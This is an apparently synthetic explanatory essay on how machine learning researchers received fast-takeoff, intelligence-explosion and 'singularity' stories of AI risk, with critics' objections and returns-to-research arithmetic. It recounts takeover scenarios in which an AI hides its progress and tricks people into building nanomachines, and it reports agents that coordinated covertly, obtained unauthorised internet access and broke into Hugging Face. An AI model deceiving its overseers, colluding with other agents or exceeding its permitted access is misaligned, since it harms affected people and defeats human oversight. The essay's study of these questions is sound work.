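# Fast takeoff, self-improving AI and nanotechnology: how machine learning researchers received these stories of AI risk

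## The overnight-takeover story and the separate claims inside it

The worry that machines might outthink people and escape their control is about as old as the electronic computer. In the 2000s and 2010s, advocates of work on AI risk often described the risk through a story in which a single program rapidly improves itself, acquires powerful technology and takes over the world. Many machine learning researchers, who develop the statistical methods behind today's AI, dismissed the story as science fiction. Some advocates later replaced it with slower scenarios involving the kinds of AI systems those researchers already knew.

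In rough outline, the classic story begins when a research group builds a program that can write software, including AI software, as well as a good human programmer. The program rewrites parts of itself, and each new version is better at making the next. Within days, or overnight in the shortest tellings, it goes from roughly human ability to being as far beyond its makers as they are beyond mice. No rival project is close. The program hides its progress and pays or tricks someone into mixing a first batch of molecules, which gives it microscopic machines that build more machines. In some later versions these are "diamondoid" machines, made of stiff carbon lattices. The program's makers specified its goals badly, and those goals leave no room for human beings. By the time anyone understands what is happening, nobody can stop it.

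### Where the parts came from

Several people contributed to this story. Alan Turing raised the worry about control in 1951. In his lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the AI researcher Yorick Wilks quotes Turing's warning that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should "feel greatly humbled". A timeline of the idea by Muehlhauser (2012) includes a blunter passage from the same year, in which Turing expected the machines to take control at some stage.

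The feedback loop came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. He had described it by 1959, and Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave it the form usually quoted since. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He did not estimate how much harder each improvement might be than the last, and most of the later dispute is about that question.

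Good was hopeful about this prospect. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also found it curious that so few people made the point outside science fiction, so the argument's founding text already mentions the genre that researchers would later hold against it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but thought the proviso about docility far too comfortable, because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

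Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), put all the parts together. In his chapter on AI for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he answered readers who thought AI progress too slow for any explosion by describing the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006. Each generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so there were about 1,200 generations in two minutes. Since 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is about 2, the intensity doubled every two minutes. The physicists had added uranium and graphite steadily, yet the reactor's behaviour changed abruptly.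 Yudkowsky thought the same might hold for AI. If one self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, the process dies out; if it leads to 1.0006, it runs away. He fairly called the comparison "loosely analogous", since it explains how a smooth build-up can end in a jump but gives no reason to place AI's number on either side of 1.

Yudkowsky's chapter is also more hedged than its reputation suggests. He warned that each added detail makes a story less probable but more convincing, and he presented his route to molecular machines as one "imaginable" path. He gave three reasons for assuming large jumps in intelligence, and only the third was a forecast. First, the assumption was conservative, as when an engineer designs a bridge to carry trucks so that it can also carry cars. Second, it discouraged people from building AI that they did not understand. Third, he thought large jumps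 were probable. If none came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AI systems safe. The overnight takeover was therefore partly a stress test for safety proposals and partly a prediction, but readers who met it as a story had little chance of distinguishing the two.

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and co-editor of that volume, gave these ideas their academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He modeled the speed of improvement as the effort and skill applied to it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He argued that almost any final goal would give a capable system reasons to preserve itself, protect its goals and gather resources. He also described a takeover scenario in phases, with covert preparation before an open strike. Another chapter covers worlds in which many systems compete and none dominates, but both critics and admirers tended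 to remember the scenario in which a single system wins.

### Five claims

Taken apart, the story makes five claims:

1. *Self-improvement.* AI systems can do the work of improving AI systems.
2. *Speed.* That improvement carries AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks.
3. *Lead.* One system gets so far ahead that nobody else can check it.
4. *Means.* The leading system has a physical way of winning.
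5. *Goals.* What the system aims at conflicts with what people want.

Several technical terms in the debate refer to particular claims on this list. *Recursive self-improvement* means that an AI system improves itself or its successor, which then does the same better or faster. *Automated AI research* means that AI systems do the work of the engineers and scientists who develop AI, which need not involve any program editing its own code. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with days or weeks counted as fast and years or decades as slow. A *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The lead required depends on the period and the rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, published on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, points out that a technology that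 would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be harder than destruction, so an AI system could conceivably cause a catastrophe without ever being able to rule.

"Intelligence explosion" is the most ambiguous of these terms because it combines the first two claims. Here it means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that years of progress take months or less. This definition follows Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), replying to a mathematical objection, required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, and gave no figure for the pace. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives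 on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave interviewees a definition in which the process also continues without human intervention past a certain point. A researcher could consistently accept the claim under one of these definitions and reject it under another.

A person can hold any one of the five claims without the others. Self-improvement, for example, need not be explosive. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, which help to produce better chips, and Chan and colleagues cite this as a feedback loop that nobody would call an explosion. If each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last, AI can contribute to its own development for decades while progress slows. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen and how fast it would be. The academics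 were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies.

Yudkowsky's chapter also describes two ways an AI's ability might jump suddenly without self-improvement. The first is by analogy with human evolution. Selection pressure on the brains of early humans was more or less steady for millions of years, and then their effectiveness rose sharply within a few tens of thousands of years. In the second, a promising prototype might attract investors, whose money buys a thousand times the computing power, though Yudkowsky doubted that ability would rise in proportion.

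Whether speed produces a single winner depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Chan and his co-authors think an intelligence explosion could turn one state's modest military lead into a decisive one, but they also allow that capabilities might spread quickly enough for the checks between states and companies to survive. A lead can also arise without an explosion. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI takes over the internet's computing power first and keeps every later system from doing the same.

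Powerful AI and powerful physical technology could each arrive without the other. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an international consortium that develops molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) and has to defend the world against malicious self-copying devices before any powerful AI exists. A system could also be superhuman at every kind of thinking and still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and permits. Chan and colleagues list these delays as reasons why even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much.

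The claim about goals may be the one listeners most often confuse with the others. Yudkowsky called this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone argues that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument gives no reason to think the system would have that goal. An argument that a superintelligence would cause extinction also needs a reason to think its goals would lead there. Yudkowsky tried to provide one with examples of badly specified goals, such as an AI that learns to value smiling human faces and, once powerful enough, satisfies that criterion by tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

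An AI system can conflict with human intentions without being superintelligent. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues use the case to illustrate how systems can act outside the limits that their operators set. The incident required neither an intelligence explosion nor a decisive lead. The other claims in the story could also all hold without a conflict between the AI and the people who control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the think tank Forethought, lists takeover by whichever humans control a superintelligence as a separate danger. Such a takeover would go more smoothly if the machine obeyed its owners exactly.

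Because these claims are separate, a story of AI risk can keep some and drop others. What people now call a *gradual failure story* keeps the claim about goals but drops the claims about speed and a single leader. In this story, people lose control over years, through many systems already in use, none of which makes a sudden leap. Ruling out overnight self-improvement therefore doesn't rule out this story.

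### The claim, the telling and the teller

A researcher who dismisses the overnight-takeover story may be rejecting the claim, the way it is told, or the person telling it. She may think the claim is false because, say, improvements to AI get harder too fast for a runaway. She may dislike the example, the vocabulary or the amount of lurid detail. Or the teller's training or affiliations may give her no reason to listen. These reactions look the same from outside because in each case she stops reading. A milder example will win over someone who disliked the telling but not someone who thinks the claim is false, and it may take a different author to reach someone who distrusts the teller.

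Some of the recorded reactions concern only the wording. Two of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed disliked the term "intelligence explosion". A scientist at one of the leading companies defended "singularity", a word many people associate with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as a good term "though it is mocked". Chan and colleagues listed "atom-by-atom manufacturing", which is close to the technology at the climax of the overnight story, among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion.

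The effect of who tells the story is harder to isolate, although the history comes close to a natural comparison. Good was an established statistician writing in an academic yearbook. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retold his argument in a few sentences, then immediately said that their institute existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. A sceptic could take that as a charity's appeal for support. When Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki put their names to a version of the argument in 2026, there was much less reason for that suspicion. But the claim had also changed. It was now about research staff and computing power, and it set out the obstacles one by one. AI itself had changed too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much difference the names alone made.

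### What "persuaded" can mean

People who argue about which story works better often treat four results as one. The first is that readers like a text. Brundage (2015), reviewing *Superintelligence* in the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature and called it a must-read for anyone interested in humanity's long-term future. A reviewer can say this about a book and still reject its conclusions.

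Agreement is a stronger result, but it proves little about the text if the reader agreed beforehand. Showing that a story changed a belief requires asking the same people before and after they read it, or comparing them with similar people who read something else. Very few discussions of these stories rest on such evidence. Bostrom said in an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, that he thought he had achieved his first objective, since many people now took the problem seriously, "including some technical people". He was judging the success of his own project, and taking a problem seriously is more than liking a book about it but less than believing the book.

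Changing one's work is the most demanding result a risk story can have, and it doesn't always follow from belief. Of the 25 researchers in the 2025 interviews, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of the 25 worked at the companies trying hardest to automate it, so at least two of those who named the risk worked at these companies. A count of opinions is not enough to tell whether they took the job, or chose their projects there, because of the worry.

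A listener who finds one story absurd may also discount the next argument from the same people, even a sober one, and none of these four results measures that effect. Did leading with the overnight takeover make advocates of AI safety less credible to machine learning researchers? And did the gradual stories do better with those researchers, changing what they believed and worked on as well as how politely they responded? The second question is hard to answer from history alone, because AI systems improved enormously while the gradual stories spread, and a researcher who changed her mind in that period may have been responding to the systems.

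## The word "singularity" and the association with Ray Kurzweil

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to work on advanced AI. The name later became a problem because "singularity" had several meanings, and after 2005 many people who recognised the word connected it with Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Someone who wanted to discuss machines that improve themselves could end up having to defend Kurzweil's predictions about immortality.

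### Three meanings of one word

Vernor Vinge popularised the word with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He used it for a limit on prediction, arguing that once intelligences greater than ours drive events, "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because those who tried to extrapolate carefully "felt an opaque wall across the future". Vinge's singularity doesn't strictly require AI, since he listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: single computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do the same, people joined very closely to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, though Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical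 progress in mind.

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is the idea that machines that design better machines would set off a runaway. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* points out that Good never used the word "singularity". Vinge connected the word to Good's idea by calling the intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted the price and performance of computing over about a century, found exponential growth, and argued that the same pattern runs through technology in general. An exponential curve has no special moment, since something that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in any decade. Kurzweil thought the doubling times were shrinking too, which makes the curve steeper but still gives it no breaking point. He therefore dated the singularity by choosing a threshold and estimating when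 the curve would pass it. He chose 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

These ideas can conflict. Good's loop doesn't depend on computers getting steadily cheaper, and it could begin after decades of disappointing progress. Vinge's limit on prediction fits badly with Kurzweil's method, since anyone who thinks forecasting fails at the singularity has little basis for describing life after it. A long stall in computing would count against Kurzweil's idea, while Good's would be weakened if each improvement to AI were much harder to find than the last. Vinge's claim depends on whether people can understand minds greater than their own, which was disputed early on. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about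 this with Vinge and Yudkowsky on a mailing list for technological optimists, in a thread that began with the question of whether humans could understand "posthumans".

In practice people, including Vinge, mixed the meanings. He based his forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### What Kurzweil added, and who attacked it

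Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, and he was hopeful about what would follow. He expected people to extend their lives indefinitely, send microscopic robots through their bloodstreams, and eventually upload their minds by copying the patterns of their brains into computers. Humans and machines would merge. Vinge had been much gloomier, writing that the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility and perhaps not the scariest.

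Critics still mix Vinge's idea of the singularity with Kurzweil's. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critique of AI speculation by an artist and scholar, describes the singularity as a "benevolent co-evolution" of human and machine intelligence and cites Vinge among its originators. It also repeats the best-known joke about the singularity, "the rapture of the geeks".

In June 2008 the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the singularity. In it, the science journalist John Horgan argued that neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding how brains encode thoughts, so uploading a mind was a long way off. The physicist Richard Jones attacked the idea of tiny medical robots. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* for *Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware would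 not be enough, because human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of thought, which gets harder to extend as it deepens. They called this difficulty the "complexity brake". They accepted that a singularity might happen one day. Kurzweil replied that software had been improving exponentially too.

Much of this criticism does not address Good's argument, because someone can reject mind uploading and the 2045 date and still worry about machines that design better machines. The complexity brake is an exception, because it would slow a self-improving program as well as a human laboratory. Horgan, Jones and Allen were not machine learning researchers. Their articles show that the singularity had a poor reputation among scientifically literate people, but they do not show what the people building AI thought of it.

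### The AAAI panel

A better record of AI researchers' views comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's published list of 25 members includes prominent machine learning researchers such as Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich and Andrew Ng, along with the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Nineteen of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

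The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures knew of the intelligence explosion from sources besides Kurzweil. AAAI's description of the panel's task refers to Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and the panellists reviewed earlier writing on computers that design more intelligent computers. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely.

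In the report, Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as the best representative of the utopian view. They also said some panellists saw a perception of urgency among non-experts, and cited *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same title as examples. So Kurzweil's success was part of the reason the panel thought the public needed reassurance.

The report summarizes opinion and gives little argument for it. It mentions a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but does not state it. The closest it comes to giving a reason is a remark that AI had progressed gradually, at a pace researchers themselves found somewhat disappointing. The panel was less dismissive than the phrase "overall skepticism" suggests. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, and members shared support for work on verifying how complex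 systems behave. A collection of academic papers reprinted the report in 2012, still as an interim report.

About five years after the panel, Selman looked back on it in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that the panel had felt the topic needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings of risk had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of attempts. He also listed deep learning, whose success many researchers had failed to anticipate, and the scale of commercial investment. He did not list better arguments, clearer terms or more respectable advocates among the reasons. This is one person's account, but Selman had co-chaired the panel and was describing his own colleagues.

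### The Institute gives up the name

The Singularity Institute had helped create the association it later regretted. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and Kurzweil spoke at the first one. The Summit brought in money and interested people. GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator, did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky planned to attend the Summit to learn more.

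In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique published in May 2012, Karnofsky wrote that the Institute's claims for its work were wrong and badly argued, that the work might even raise the risk of catastrophe, and that the organisation was poorly suited to the task. One of his main arguments concerned "tool" AI, which would work out an answer and display it, as a route planner does, without pursuing goals of its own. In the discussion below the critique, Yudkowsky replied that calling a powerful system a tool would not make its mathematics much easier to get right.

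Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, had read a draft of Karnofsky's critique, which addressed both the argument and the organisation. He said its complaints were either correct, especially those about past organisational competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought the main disagreement was about method, specifically whether a tiny chance of achieving an enormous goal was a good enough reason to donate.

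The Institute started to reconsider its name five weeks after the critique appeared. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, described a potential supporter who had sent the Institute's short summary to an AI researcher and asked whether its authors were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a criticism of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which made no claims about accelerating technology. The post also mentioned a friend in Britain who avoided the word because his acquaintances thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

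The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. MIRI (2013), which did not mention Kurzweil, explained that the Institute had sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation he had co-founded, and had agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two. Its market research had also found that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name was deliberately general, like those of university laboratories, and reflected a move towards technical research.

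Nick Bostrom dropped the word for a reason closer to the one in the LessWrong post. In *Superintelligence* he explained that people had used "singularity" in many senses and that it had acquired techno-utopian connotations. Most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more precise terms.

### Did the name do damage?

MIRI had a practical reason to separate itself from Singularity University, as supporters' comments on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* show. One said that almost every journalist he spoke to mixed up the two organisations. Another said that when he mentioned the Institute in the pub, people who knew the word "singularity" said "ah, Kurzweil!"

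It is less certain whether the name put off AI researchers. The evidence is mostly stories from the Institute's own supporters, one of whom objected at the time that the Institute was considering an expensive change on the basis of "mere anecdote". The story of the forwarded summary also has another possible explanation. A commenter on the same proposal to change the name noted that the summary's first paragraph described AI "snowballing" past some threshold, so the researcher may have skimmed it and found that claim as implausible as Kurzweil's curves. Another commenter said a prestigious academic had dismissed the Institute because of its name. Someone asked in reply whether he would have dismissed it anyway after reading further, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity.

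The name didn't repel everyone in the field. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the Institute, told Karnofsky in 2011 that Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, had said in a talk that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right" (GiveWell, 2011). Like the other anecdotes, this one comes from a supporter and deserves the same caution. Google itself hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012, a month before the Institute changed its name.

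Events after the change don't settle the question either. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, relations with AI researchers improved while Muehlhauser was director, from 2011 to 2015. But in those years the Institute also turned from public outreach to mathematical research and became more professionally run, and deep learning took off. Funding later improved too, and by July 2022 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky went on to lead, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. But Karnofsky's objections in 2012 were to the Institute's reasoning and management, which a new name could not fix.

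*Superintelligence* offers a rough comparison, because it made a similar argument without the word "singularity". Goertzel (2015), a review by an AI developer, discussed Bostrom's ideas alongside Yudkowsky's. Bostrom's book reached people the Institute had not, but avoiding the word may not be the reason, since the book also had an Oxford philosopher as its author, a university press behind it and much better timing.

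The press still linked Bostrom to the singularity after he dropped the word. Pacific Standard's review, *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, compared his distinctions between slow and fast takeoff to quarrels over the timing of the Rapture. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traced his ideas to his years in a movement that expected the Singularity.

Selman's slides offer a small clue that the reception of these ideas depended partly on who presented them. The slides recommend "Friendly AI by design", using the Institute's term for AI that is safe for people, but they put the name of Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, beside it.

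The Institute's name probably put some researchers off talking to it in the first place. It was probably not the main reason AI researchers rejected the argument, since the AAAI panel doubted Good's version as well as the "coming singularity". But the panel met partly because a popular book had alarmed the public, and this may have made it less patient with more careful arguments related to the book's.

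### The word comes back

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from beyond which nothing returns. The image suggests Vinge, who used "singularity" for a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, but most of the essay is closer to Kurzweil. Altman described smooth progress in which astonishing things soon become routine, and made forecasts for particular years, including AI systems with novel insights in 2026. Calling the singularity gentle is also hard to reconcile with Vinge's sense of the word, because it is a prediction about what comes after.

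Altman's choice of title shows that a company leader no longer expected the word to embarrass him, but it is weaker evidence about researchers. The scientist who defended the word to Field and colleagues granted that people mock it. This scientist also compared the singularity to an event horizon, but meant that we can't see what a rapidly self-improving system would look like. Most of the other interviewees used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" more or less interchangeably. However, only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and people who find the subject ridiculous were probably less likely to accept.

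Grba's critique, which comes from outside machine learning, contains the sharpest recent mockery among these sources. Researchers who now work on the underlying idea tend to use other names for it. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest, scheduled a 2026 workshop on "AI with Recursive Self Improvement". Horvitz, who convened the sceptical panel of 2008–09, co-wrote a 2026 paper with Chan, Winter and colleagues that has "intelligence explosion" in its title.

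## The intelligence explosion argument and researchers' published objections

The AAAI panel of 2008–09 gave almost no reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. Several well-known AI researchers published theirs between 2014 and 2017: François Chollet, who wrote the popular deep learning library Keras; Toby Walsh and Ernest Davis, AI professors in Sydney and New York; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who led AI research at the company now called Meta. They objected to different parts of the argument, and some of their objections have held up much better than others.

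### The argument in five premises

Good went from an ultraintelligent machine to an explosion in a single sentence. A fuller version of his argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems do it better.
3. Improvements don't become too much harder to find as AI advances.
4. Nothing outside the loop, such as computing power, data, experiments or physical time, holds it back.
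5. The result arrives faster than people can respond to it.

Self-improvement need not be explosive, so the argument also has to rule out diminishing returns and outside limits. The result becomes an emergency only if people can't react in time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system gains by using its intelligence to increase its intelligence. This mainly concerns the third premise.

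Most of the critics did not deny that machines would overtake people. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, wrote that he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, as many of his colleagues did. He doubted only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. LeCun has also granted that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of his views.

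### Can AI improve AI?

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that no machine could be intelligent in a general enough way for such an explosion, because intelligence is always specialised, so that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

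Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that "all possible problems" consists almost entirely of noise, which nobody needs to predict. His example was a coin with an unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule of Laplace's puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two-thirds. The rule gains nothing on a fair coin, but it can learn any bias. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans are the most general possible.

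Chollet also argued that if the quality of a brain determined what its owner could do, people with extreme IQs would take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly the same design. If an ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each gene, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to build a complicated new ability that way. He concluded that we can learn little about machines with very different designs from the gap between clever and ordinary people, just as we can learn little about people from the cleverest chimpanzee. His reply removes Chollet's evidence from human geniuses, but it includes no estimate of what a larger or faster machine could do.

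Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole creates AI, so a future AI could no more build its own successor than a single person could. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days of playing against itself surpassed everything people had learned about Go. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because every game ends with a clear winner and a computer can easily play millions of them. Chan and colleagues say that this kind of practice has worked in mathematics and coding, but that nobody knows how widely it will generalise.

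Walsh thought one of the strongest objections was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving yourself at it. He pointed out that deep learning had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, but no speech recogniser had improved deep learning. People had made the improvements to deep learning, with difficulty. People also find it much easier to learn a new task than to become better learners in general.

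This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it is now out of date. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that an automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Chollet's picture of AI as confined to narrow tasks like Go and image labelling is equally outdated. Neither man foresaw that systems trained mostly on text would learn to program.

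A narrower form of Walsh's objection still stands. Fifteen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished carrying out research from having good research ideas, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student explained that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while machine learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Chan and colleagues cite some evidence against this view, from work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. But they also note that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest model, fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

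Walsh also questioned why human-level intelligence should be the tipping point. He wrote that Copernicus and Darwin had shown people that they were less special than they thought, and that the same might be true of human intelligence. Proponents replied that people are the only animals able to design intelligent machines. Walsh thought this assumed the conclusion, because people might not be clever enough to design a machine that sets off an intelligence explosion. The current version of the argument partly avoids this problem because it requires systems that can replace the staff of an AI company, and such systems could be worse than people at many other things.

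### Is faster the same as better?

Two critics separately warned against confusing speed with intelligence. Walsh, adapting an image from Vinge, said that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, argued that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do but takes ten times as long.

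Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that saving time was exactly what worried Bostrom. At a million times human speed, AI scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Bensinger accepted that a discovery might first require building a huge particle accelerator, and that construction would then limit the pace and make it easier for people to keep watch.

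A million-fold speedup would help enormously with any problem that needs only thought, but Davis was right that it would not by itself produce a better kind of thought. Chan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, and that improvements in quality could therefore matter more than their calculations assume.

Davis's other main complaint was that Bostrom wrote equations for intelligence as if it were a single quantity, like temperature. He believed that Bostrom's expectation of a quick rise from human to superhuman intelligence depended on this simplification. Bensinger answered that Bostrom had offered the equations only as illustrations. Bensinger preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which begins with programming ability. In that version, if people can build systems that program better than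 people do, those systems can build even better programmers. Programming ability is easier to define than intelligence, but researchers who try to measure this loop still face the problem Davis identified, because they need one number for how good AI software is.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

Walsh expected AI to run out of easy improvements, observing that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then stall. He also gave an example of how self-improvement could continue forever but produce only a limited gain. If a system's first improvement adds half its original ability, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, then however many times the system improves itself, it never becomes more than twice as capable as it was originally.

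Chollet argued that science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, because better science produces better tools for doing science. Yet he thought scientific progress was roughly linear, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. More generally, he claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially.

Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has long grown roughly exponentially. This refutes Chollet's general claim but doesn't support an explosion, since an economy that grows 3 per cent every year never has a year of 300 per cent growth. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human institutions and the need for every new scientist to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas software can be copied.

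In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He also thought humanity had a real chance of creating a technology that destroys it, but he objected to treating computer systems as a new species with minds of their own, which he compared to explaining the weather by the moods of gods.

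Economists have since provided better evidence for Chollet's side. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. The question is whether an AI workforce could grow fast enough to make up for this.

### The arithmetic of diminishing returns

Researchers summarise the balance as the returns to research effort, or *r*. This is the number of times AI software doubles in capability or efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort spent on it so far. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the total effort produces one and a half doublings in software, and if *r* is 0.7, it produces less than one.

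Now suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort per day. Two things then happen each time the software doubles:

- The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last one did.
- The workforce supplies effort twice as fast.

Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce is twice the size, so it takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long. When *r* is 0.7, for example, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much effort and takes about 1.35 times as long.

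| *r* | Each doubling takes | If the first doubling takes 6 months, the sixth takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | about 26 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 6 months |
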